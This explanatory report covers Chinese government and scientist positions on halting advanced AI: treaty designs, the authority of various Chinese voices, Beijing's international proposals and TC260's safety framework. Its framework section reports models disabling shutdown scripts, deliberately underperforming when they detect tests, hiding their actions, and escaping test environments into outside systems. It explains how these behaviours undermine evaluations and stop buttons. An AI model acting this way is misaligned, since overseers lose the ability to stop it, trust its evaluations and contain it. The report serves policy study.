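# Chinese government and scientist positions on halting advanced AI

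## What would halting advanced AI mean, and who speaks for China?

Some scientists, campaigners and research groups want governments to halt the development of the most capable AI systems. They mainly fear loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. No such halt would last long without China. The United States and China host most development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Whether the Chinese state would agree to stop depends a good deal on the kind of halt proposed, and establishing its position requires deciding whose statements count as China's.

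### Two designs for a halt

A prohibition is a rule that forbids building a class of AI, such as superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks), from the day the rule takes effect until stated conditions for lifting it are met. A capability trigger is an ability or behaviour of an AI system that, once testers observe it, requires developers to stop or pause under a rule agreed beforehand. Training can continue until a test detects the trigger, which could happen soon or not at all.

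A widely signed 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks for a prohibition but doesn't say how it would work. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, proposed some of the details in a draft treaty. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, so they set the limit low. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would have outlawed it.

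A cap on computing would become less effective over time, though. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After four years, a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve what took 3^4 = 81 times as many at the start, or about 8 × 10^25. The draft therefore also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence, though Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Existing models would keep running. The suggested conditions for lifting the ban include years of demonstrated success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting these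 conditions might take decades.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes an alternative in which limits depend on what a system can do, for instance replicating itself or carrying out cyber attacks at a given level without human help. Under a limit on self-replication, developers could train a model of any size. At agreed intervals, testers would give the model access to some ordinary computers and check whether it could copy its parameters to a new machine and start a working copy there without human help. If it could, training would stop.

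The rule would have to specify in advance how many successes in how many attempts count as a positive result, and whether the developer or a foreign inspector runs the test. It would also have to define whether the stop covers only that model or every model of similar size in every country, and whether work may resume once a retrained version no longer tests positive or only after outside experts approve new safeguards.

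Finke prefers limits that inspectors can verify more easily than limits on capabilities. Finke thinks a capability limit might need no separate condition for lifting it, since it could track the danger itself instead of a stand-in such as computing power. But nobody has a definition of capability levels that a motivated developer couldn't game, and governments would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

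Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a warning sign. They argue that developers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments must police its use as well as the training of its successors. The objection seems right for a trigger as late as self-replication. Setting the trigger at a weaker, earlier ability would reduce these problems but cause more false alarms.

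The weak point of a prohibition is deciding when to end it. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave. Finke proposes a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties still could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

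### Training, release and operation

The meaning of a halt in Chinese texts depends on exactly what would stop. Halting training prevents a new model from being created. Halting release keeps a finished model inside the company, which may neither sell access to it nor publish it for download. Shutting down a running system stops a model that is already in use, perhaps by millions of people.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that any model must go through filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it can legally launch in the country. This requirement applies at launch, after the model has been trained. Other Chinese rules tend to apply even later. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write targeted rules for particular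 technologies and uses. The 2026 rules cover AI agents, human-like companion services, synthetic media and the labelling of AI-generated content.

The most senior Chinese statement on the subject fits the same pattern. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi (2026) asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures "to forestall loss of control". All of these can apply to existing systems, and Xi did not mention stopping a training run. Commenting on the speech in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group observed there that for now China imposes only modest requirements on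 foundation models, the general-purpose systems underneath the applications.

Shutdown has another limit that is particularly relevant to China. An order to switch a system off works only while somebody controls the computers it runs on. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, nobody can recall the copies, so a halt would have to come before release. Xi encouraged open source in the same speech.

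### Whose word counts

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) puts statements by the Chinese government and by prominent individuals in one list, beginning with Xi's keynote. The list shows that many people in China worry about AI, but a reader has to sort the statements by the speaker's rank to learn the state's position.

China-watchers have a rule for this. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, holds that the authority of an official comment depends on where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) built a guide on her advice, after watching foreign journalists quote the nationalist tabloid Global Times as the voice of Beijing. Miller was thinking of foreign policy, and 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* cautions that her lists are incomplete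 and do not deal with domestic affairs. Adapted to AI, her principle gives roughly this order:

| Voice | Typical texts | What they can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the Politburo | Speeches, summaries of study sessions | The direction of policy, seldom the detail |
| State Council and ministries | Government work report, plans, regulations | Priorities, budgets, binding duties |
| Foreign Ministry | Spokespeople's statements, position papers | What China tells other governments |
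| CAC and TC260, its standards committee | Filing rules, technical standards, guidance such as the AI Safety Governance Framework | What a developer must, or should, do before launch |
| Ministry of State Security | Articles by the minister, public warnings | Which threats the security services see |
| Party outlets such as Qiushi and People's Daily | Editorials, pen-name commentary, signed articles | Depends on who signs |
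| Advisers and academics | Interviews, dialogues, joint statements | What experts think and may say in public |
| Companies | Pledges, safety policies | Their own conduct, within the state's rules |

The order of the middle rows can depend on the subject. A CAC rule counts for more than anything the Foreign Ministry tells reporters when the subject is what a Chinese laboratory may launch. A document's form also matters, because the same office may issue both binding regulations and non-binding frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework only as a technical reference and a possible foundation for later policy.

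Statements by more senior speakers tend to be vaguer. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote for DigiChina that Xi's keynote was the first time she knew of that he had mentioned AI "loss of control". But "control" in Chinese AI policy, she wrote, can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she was not sure that the leadership worries about misaligned AI in the way safety researchers do.

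Statements by people below the top leadership are more specific but commit the state to less. Some advisers have real access to policymakers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. Scholars at Tsinghua University give details that officials avoid. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), for example, report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that unofficial talks with American experts have covered loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats. This is good evidence of what Chinese experts discuss, but it doesn't show what the Politburo has decided.

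Party outlets cause the most confusion because the same outlet publishes texts with very different levels of authority. A People's Daily editorial represents the views of the Party's Central Committee. Commentary under a collective pen name has less authority, and a scholar's signed article has less still.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a People's Daily commentator that it was better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to rush towards superintelligence. China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, ran excerpts from the interview in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development* (2026). The opinion is Zeng's, and the editors added a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's, but a hurried reader could mistake the article for a Party call to slow down.

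A month later the government published its 15th Five-Year Plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026), a newsletter that reviewed every mention of AI in the text, describes such plans as among China's most authoritative policy documents. The plan calls for exploring paths towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its only concrete examples of AI risk are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. This does not strictly contradict Zeng, who regards AGI as a useful tool and warns only about superintelligence. Still, nothing in the newsletter's account suggests that Zeng's advice had become policy.

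Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that non-authoritative articles indicate "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". The interview is therefore evidence that arguing for slower work on superintelligence falls within those bounds.

The same care applies to Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. The introduction to a translation of an earlier article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, describes the journal as highly authoritative on official ideology, partly because so many ministers and provincial leaders write in it. Other authors are specialists, such as Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy. In May 2026, Yu (2026) wrote in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI") that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". The article's evidence is mostly that leading models now update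 in weeks instead of months. It would be a mistake to report the phrase as an official finding that AI systems have begun to improve themselves.

Headlines abroad can present one person's view as China's position. *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (trackingpeoplesdaily, 2026) translates a signed article by a former industry minister. The newsletter's text is more accurate than its title, describing the article as one significant perspective within the elite.

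### "Development and security"

Officials of every rank use the phrase "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Chen (2026), in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, compares the two to the wings of one body and the wheels of one vehicle, and says neither can last without the other. Xi placed the pairing in his national security doctrine in 2014, and it reached economic planning only in the late 2010s, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*. It was a correction after years in which local officials' standing depended on growth figures. Many officials found the phrase hard to apply, so by 2022 Party committees were studying a manual with a chapter on it.

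The formula's implications for a halt are open to argument. Chen wants the country to advance development "without pause" while never relaxing on security, which, read literally, leaves little room for stopping anything. But "development" here means the development of the whole country, and the Party has curbed particular industries in the name of development. The same rethinking of growth, for example, led to a campaign against excess capacity in steel and aluminium. The formula does not rule out restraining AI, but an official who wanted to do so could not argue from danger alone and would have to explain how the restraint helped development.

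The second half of the pair, *anquan* (安全), is hard to translate because it covers both "safety", meaning the prevention of accidents, and "security", meaning protection against deliberate attack or abuse. In his keynote, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text uses "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a translation for the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety". One Chinese standard has the official English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly used "safety" because they judged that the drafters mainly had accidents in mind.

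*Anquan* also covers the security of the regime. Standards that the CAC issued in March 2025 list 31 *anquan* risks and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. China Media Project found that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Its researcher Alex Colville used this to dispute the view that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. He was responding to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that the term has begun to include international worries about existential risk. Both may well be right, since the term is broad enough to cover runaway AI as well as censorship. A Chinese promise of AI *anquan* is therefore hard to interpret unless it lists the risks it covers.

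## What does Beijing ask for in its international proposals on AI?

China's three main texts on what it wants other governments to do about AI are the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and Xi's keynote of July 2026. In them, China mainly asks for access to the technology and a share in writing the rules. It does not propose a halt, a ban on any class of systems, a limit on computing power or a capability threshold. The safety passages are short, but they include several tools that a capability threshold would need.

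### The "stop button" and the 2023 Initiative

China's plainest official statement about stopping AI predates all three texts. At a UN Security Council briefing on AI on 18 July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, proposed five principles. Under the second, on safety and controllability, he asked for more testing over the whole "life cycle" of AI, so that people would always have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The full text, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), doesn't explain who would press the button or what would make a moment critical.

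Zhang asked for an ability to stop, which a government could provide by requiring an off switch on every running system. "Life cycle" would normally include training, so the remark could cover halting a training run, though nothing in the speech shows that he meant this. He then said that leading technology companies should avoid "developing or using" risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences. Taken literally, this goes further, because it asks companies not to build certain technologies, but Zhang did not name the technologies or a penalty.

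MIRI includes the speech in its list of promising signals from China but shortens one sentence, which makes Zhang sound firmer. In MIRI's quotation, he says it is necessary to regulate the development of AI. In the full sentence, he says it is necessary to take "people-oriented" and "AI for good" as the basic principles for regulating it. He then says countries should be free to set up systems that suit their own conditions.

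Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative three months later at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's UN ambassador then sent it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) proposes testing AI according to its level of risk, with "tiered and category-based management". It also calls for research and development bodies to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". On a strict reading, "always" rules out building a system that nobody knows how to control, which is close to what supporters of a prohibition want. But the Initiative doesn't set out how to test whether a developer has met this standard or what happens if it hasn't.

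Much of the rest of the Initiative says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a diplomatic reference to American controls on chip exports. It also opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs, among other uses, and asks for prudence in military applications. All of these points could apply equally to weak and powerful models.

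The Initiative's last paragraph supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution "to govern AI". This is the most ambitious institutional idea in the three texts, since a body that actually governed AI could in principle enforce a halt. The Initiative does not specify what powers the institution would have.

### The Action Plan's thirteen points

The World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025. Eight of its thirteen points are mainly about development and access: seizing opportunities (point 1), innovation (2), use in industry (3), infrastructure (4), open-source ecosystems (5), data (6), public-sector adoption (9) and helping developing countries build capacity (12). Four others deal with energy and the environment (7), technical standards (8), the UN (11) and forums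 for companies and researchers (13), and one is mainly about safety (10).

Another reader might count the points slightly differently. Point 11 could be counted in the development group, because its stated goal includes helping developing countries bridge the digital divide. Other points also mention safety in passing. Point 9, for example, asks for regular safety assessments of AI used in public services, and point 5 asks for safety guidelines in open-source communities.

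Some of the development points would be hard to reconcile with a low cap on computing. Point 4 calls on countries to build data centres and computing power faster, and point 2 encourages "bold experimentation". Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, regards this emphasis on development as the plan's main achievement. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025) describes a shift from "technology-centric" to "development-centric" governance.

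Point 10 is one paragraph long. The list below gives its main tools and what each would have to do under a capability trigger.

| Tool in point 10 | What it involves | What a capability trigger would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Timely assessment, with targeted prevention and response | Assessment during training, at agreed intervals |
| Categorised and tiered management | Sorting AI by type and by seriousness of risk, so that duties can differ | A top tier in which the duty is to stop |
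| Testing and evaluation | A system for testing AI for risks | An agreed test and an agreed threshold |
| Information sharing | Exchange of information about safety risks and threats | Prompt notice to other governments of a positive result |
| Emergency response | Preparation for acting on those risks and threats | Authority to order a halt, and a rule on who gives the order |
| Traceability | Tracking AI services to prevent misuse and abuse | Little during training; help in finding running copies if the halt covers operation |

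The plan includes nothing from the right-hand column. Its wording is also tentative. Countries "need to explore" tiers and traceability, though they are to "build" a testing system. Even so, a government would assemble a trigger from these parts. Liu contrasts the tiered approach with "one-size-fits-all" regulation, and a single worldwide limit on training runs would be a highly uniform rule.

Point 12 adds platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, through which one country accepts another's test results. A trigger shared between rival countries could hardly work without such recognition. If an American laboratory reported a positive test and Beijing dismissed it, Chinese developers would carry on. However, the plan lists these platforms among the ways leading AI countries can support developing ones, alongside joint laboratories and training programmes. That kind of support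 is very different from American and Chinese testers agreeing on whether a frontier model can copy itself.

Point 10 also calls for more spending on research and for AI that is more interpretable, meaning that people can work out why a system produces the output it does. Both would also help under a ban that lasts until AI is shown to be safe, because such a ban can end only if somebody does the research.

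### Xi's keynote and the missing machinery

Xi organized his July 2026 speech into four "observations", on openness and growth, risk, cultural diversity, and global governance. Only the second is about safety, and part of it complains about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. Putting safety second may still matter. Xiaomeng Lu told DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only briefly. Lu noted that Xi had also spent more time on it at a national science conference a few days earlier.

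Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. Rebecca Arcesati suggested in the same forum that "inherent" might reflect concern about flaws in the models' design. That concern would be closer to the reasons for a halt than worry about criminals misusing AI, but the only evidence for it is one adjective.

In 2023 Zhang had warned the Security Council against AI becoming a "runaway wild horse". Xi also compared AI to a horse, but his hope that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability" implies that development should continue.

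The keynote supplies some of what Zhang's stop button lacked. Laws could create a duty to stop; technical monitoring and early warning could show officials when to act; and an emergency response system could carry out the order. But Zhang had already mentioned warning and response mechanisms in 2023, and three years later Xi did not say what measurement would trigger a warning or what the authorities would then do. The Initiative, the Action Plan and the keynote do not repeat the phrase "stop button". More specific provisions appear only in China's domestic safety frameworks, which don't bind other countries.

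Xi's commitments on assistance were much more specific. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments issued a separate cooperation plan. The plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development, applications and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

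### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposals have also produced an institution, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the government suggested in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, not including the United States, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

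Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Viet Nam and Tanzania, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to *Roundup* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify. Xinhua reported that Guo was still talking about getting the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

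Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the WAICO agreement article by article. It takes effect after only three ratifications. Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave with at least a year's notice. A Council of all the members, supported by a Secretariat, decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals if this does not distort WAICO's purposes.

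WAICO's four purposes are to make AI available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap in access, and deal collectively with AI's risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" systems. Its functions are to match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, help members build capacity, support open source, and coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The listed functions do not include inspecting laboratories, licensing models or punishing members.

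WAICO's fourth purpose and its power to coordinate governance rules seem wide enough for members to discuss a safety limit, and perhaps to agree on a common test. Magliveras considers the possibility that WAICO might produce legally binding principles without a further treaty. But the agreement confines the organisation to civilian AI, so a limit would not cover military laboratories. It would also not cover American laboratories as long as the United States stays out of WAICO.

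China has also been telling prospective members not to expect limits. In July, Xinhua described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and reported that joining would place no "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room, since members might later decide that a particular constraint was necessary. The same report listed capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN as WAICO's priorities, but did not include safety limits.

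### Why the UN, sovereignty and access

In its 2023 Initiative, Beijing envisioned an institution within the UN framework, but WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Chinese officials try to reconcile the two by calling WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN, which remains the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

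The Action Plan also uses the phrase "main channel", in point 11, and backs two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over strong American objections. The Dialogue held its first session in July. Magliveras judges that these UN efforts cannot produce binding rules, and finds no discussion there of a treaty to regulate AI. Beijing's preference for the UN therefore exposes it to very little constraint for now.

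The UN is a more favourable forum for Beijing than the groups that Western governments run, which can leave China out. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority. Zhang complained to the Security Council in 2023 about "exclusive small clubs" and said that a developed country, which he didn't name, was obstructing the technology of others. Beijing also cites safety when it argues for the UN. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI reasonably counts this among its hopeful signs, since Ding was criticising the race itself. He proposed talks on robust rules with the UN at the centre.

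In these texts, sovereignty means that each government chooses its own system of AI governance and that foreign suppliers obey local law. This protects China's political controls on what models may output. Beijing could also cite sovereignty to object to foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre, though states accept inspectors by treaty when they see an advantage.

The demand for access is partly a response to American export controls. Zeng Yi, who has argued for slowing down on superintelligence, co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum based in Beijing. In it, Zeng, Wang and colleagues argue that "technological blockades" fail to stop AI from spreading and leave countries less willing to cooperate on its risks. This complicates proposals for a cap on computing, because enforcing one would require governments to track advanced chips and perhaps restrict their sale, and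 Beijing has spent years condemning such restrictions when Washington imposes them alone. Beijing might accept the same measures under a treaty that bound both sides equally, though none of the three texts discusses this possibility.

Critics see commercial and geopolitical motives in the offers to developing countries. In comments for DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China called WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to push the Global South to use Chinese AI. She added that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance organisations had not done especially well, and that she would want to see a broader membership before believing in this one. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that China would respect other countries' AI in politically sensitive cases, citing Taiwan, which is building its own language model to reduce its dependence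 on Chinese data and models.

Some Chinese scholars describe the strategy much as its critics do, but approve of it. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, who has frequent contact with officials at the planning commission and the Foreign Ministry, wrote in September 2025 that China should use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI. *China's AI Strategy*, in translation, recommends a "land-grabbing" mentality, even at a loss. Di is an academic, so his essay cannot prove what the leadership intends, but it does show that the critics did not invent the idea.

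The offers still have value for the countries that receive them. Costigan thought that they probably carry more weight with governments that have no frontier laboratory, which is nearly all of them. China could also keep its promises of training places, weather warnings and application centres if frontier training stopped, because all three can run on existing models. But if a halt also forbade the release of powerful new open-weight models, Beijing would have to withdraw part of what it has been offering the developing world since 2023.

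## How does the Chinese state plan for AI escaping human control?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the Chinese state's most detailed published account of loss of control. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, has issued a new version every September since 2024, each describing the danger more concretely than the last. The framework is only guidance, and China's binding rules are narrower and mostly apply when a company offers a model to the public. None of these rules requires a developer to stop a training run because of the capabilities a model develops.

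### How the warning changed from 2024 to 2026

TC260 published the first version of the framework on 9 September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. The framework divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people misuse it, according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), identifies this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework.

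Self-replication is also Finke's example of an ability that could trigger a halt, but TC260 was describing a scenario and not a test.

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, published in September 2025, added a scenario in which AI could start gathering resources, replicating and seeking power only after a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. If TC260 is right about the leap, there may be very little time between the first warning sign and the catastrophe. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument against waiting for a warning sign.

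TC260 also gave the problem its own principle in version 2.0 of its framework, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Wang also listed the long-term survival of humanity among the things the framework protects. The CAC published this reading but is not bound by it.

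The countermeasures also became more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists kill switches, explainability and watermarking among the technical steps in version 2.0. The Carnegie Endowment noted that a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists loss of control first and calls for a "human control system".

TC260 published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. Its preface discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems so that each generation speeds up the next. TC260 writes that AI has "already shown" a self-accelerating tendency of this kind, and that people should watch closely whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. This goes further than the committee's position in 2024, when it only declined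 to rule out a future danger. In the preface, TC260 gives no measurements to support its claim and asks only for attention and vigilance in response.

The evidence in the body of the document is better. A boxed passage on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" cites industry reports of three things that models have done:

- After a user told them to shut down, some models carried on with their task by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
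- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- Some models, trying to raise their test scores, exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems.

TC260 names no models or companies. The third item resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Chinese models have shown related behaviour. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

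TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to interrupt and safety evaluations harder to trust. The committee doesn't discuss either design of halt, but its conclusion matters for both. A capability trigger depends on evaluations, so if a model can recognise a test and underperform, the trigger may never go off and nobody will notice the failure. A stop button could also fail if the model can edit the script behind it. A prohibition from the start would avoid the problem with evaluations, since inspectors would count chips and calculations instead of testing what the model can do.

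The other addition in 3.0 is a commitment to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is the closest the framework's principles come to discussing an international halt. "Consensus" suggests that China would want other countries to agree to the norms, and the same principles give the World AI Cooperation Organization a leading role in international work on AI safety. But TC260 commits only to studying the norms and doesn't say whether they might include any kind of halt.

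### Innovation as "the first priority"

TC260's promise to study catastrophic risk comes near the end of a very long sentence. Near the start of that sentence, it says that governance should give development and security equal weight and treat promoting AI innovation and development as "the first priority" (第一要务). It then describes preventing and defusing risks as the starting point and end point of the work.

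An official could quote either half of the policy. Someone who wanted a halt could argue that a policy that starts and ends with preventing risk must allow a halt. But the two halves are not equal, because TC260 ranks only one of them first.

The more specific principles also favor development. They call for regulators to take an "inclusive" attitude to research and to use regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out new products under supervision, so that developers can make mistakes and correct them. In July, a Xinhua commentary on Xi's keynote had likewise assured readers that keeping AI controllable did not mean putting shackles on its development.

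Under the same principle, TC260 wants authorities to hold a safety bottom line and "promptly take measures" against risks to the public, national security, or human survival and development. The principle doesn't specify the measures, so they could include a halt to training or only a software patch.

### How the risk grading works

TC260 introduced principles for grading risks in version 2.0, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, and kept a grading appendix in 3.0. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

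1. Identify the risk. It may be inherent in the model, arise from an application, or be a wider effect on society. TC260 puts escape from human control in the last group.
2. Grade it on three factors: the setting in which people use the system, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of use.
3. Choose safeguards that match the grade.
4. Test again as the technology changes, and adjust the grade and the safeguards.

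Under the framework, a company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators re-examine some cases and make spot checks. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, described this process in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on").

A small shop's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours needs only light safeguards, because the setting is harmless, the system is weak and few people use it. An advanced agent that helps run a national electricity grid would rate highly on all three factors.

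A far more capable model that is still in training has no customers and no setting in which it is used. If graders looked only at present use, it would rate highly on just one factor, its level of intelligence, even if it could already copy itself to other machines. Counting its intended uses as well would help. But to turn this scheme into a capability trigger, the government would have to decide that intelligence alone can put a model in the top grade, and that the top grade means stopping. The grading principle contains neither rule and requires only that measures fit the risk.

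Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closer to defining a trigger by setting red and yellow lines for particular dangerous abilities, but these thresholds are not the regulator's.

### Does the framework reach training?

TC260 advises developers on how to train models. Version 3.0 of its framework has a set of safety guidelines for researching and developing models, separate from those for deploying, operating and using them. It lists poor safety alignment during training as a risk, since a model may then fail to learn the rules its developers intended. Version 2.0 advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, the Carnegie Endowment reported.

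A developer could follow all of this and still train a model of any size. Excluding weapons data changes what a model is trained on but doesn't stop the training. Neither the framework's principles nor its account of model risks specifies a test result that would require training to stop. CNR reports that companies should build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design and development to launch, operation and "exit". Exit would include withdrawing a system from service, but CNR doesn't describe any event that would make withdrawal compulsory.

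Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the same programme that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails. These tests are fairly ordinary compared with finding out whether a frontier model is concealing an ability. If the regulator's own specialists think the ordinary tests are inadequate, China would have a lot of work to do before it could enforce a trigger during training.

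TC260 also warns that users may remove or weaken an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It says closed models have different faults, such as opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. According to the CCTV interview that accompanied the release, 3.0 sets red lines for people who download and use open-source models.

TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a risk, saying they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Beijing has made similar complaints in its diplomacy.

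### Guidance that regulators may use as a yardstick

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is "not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Companies therefore have some reason to comply, and Wen added that doing so could win customers' trust.

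AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the first version as "enacted", so many readers could mistake it for a statute.

### What the other rules could stop

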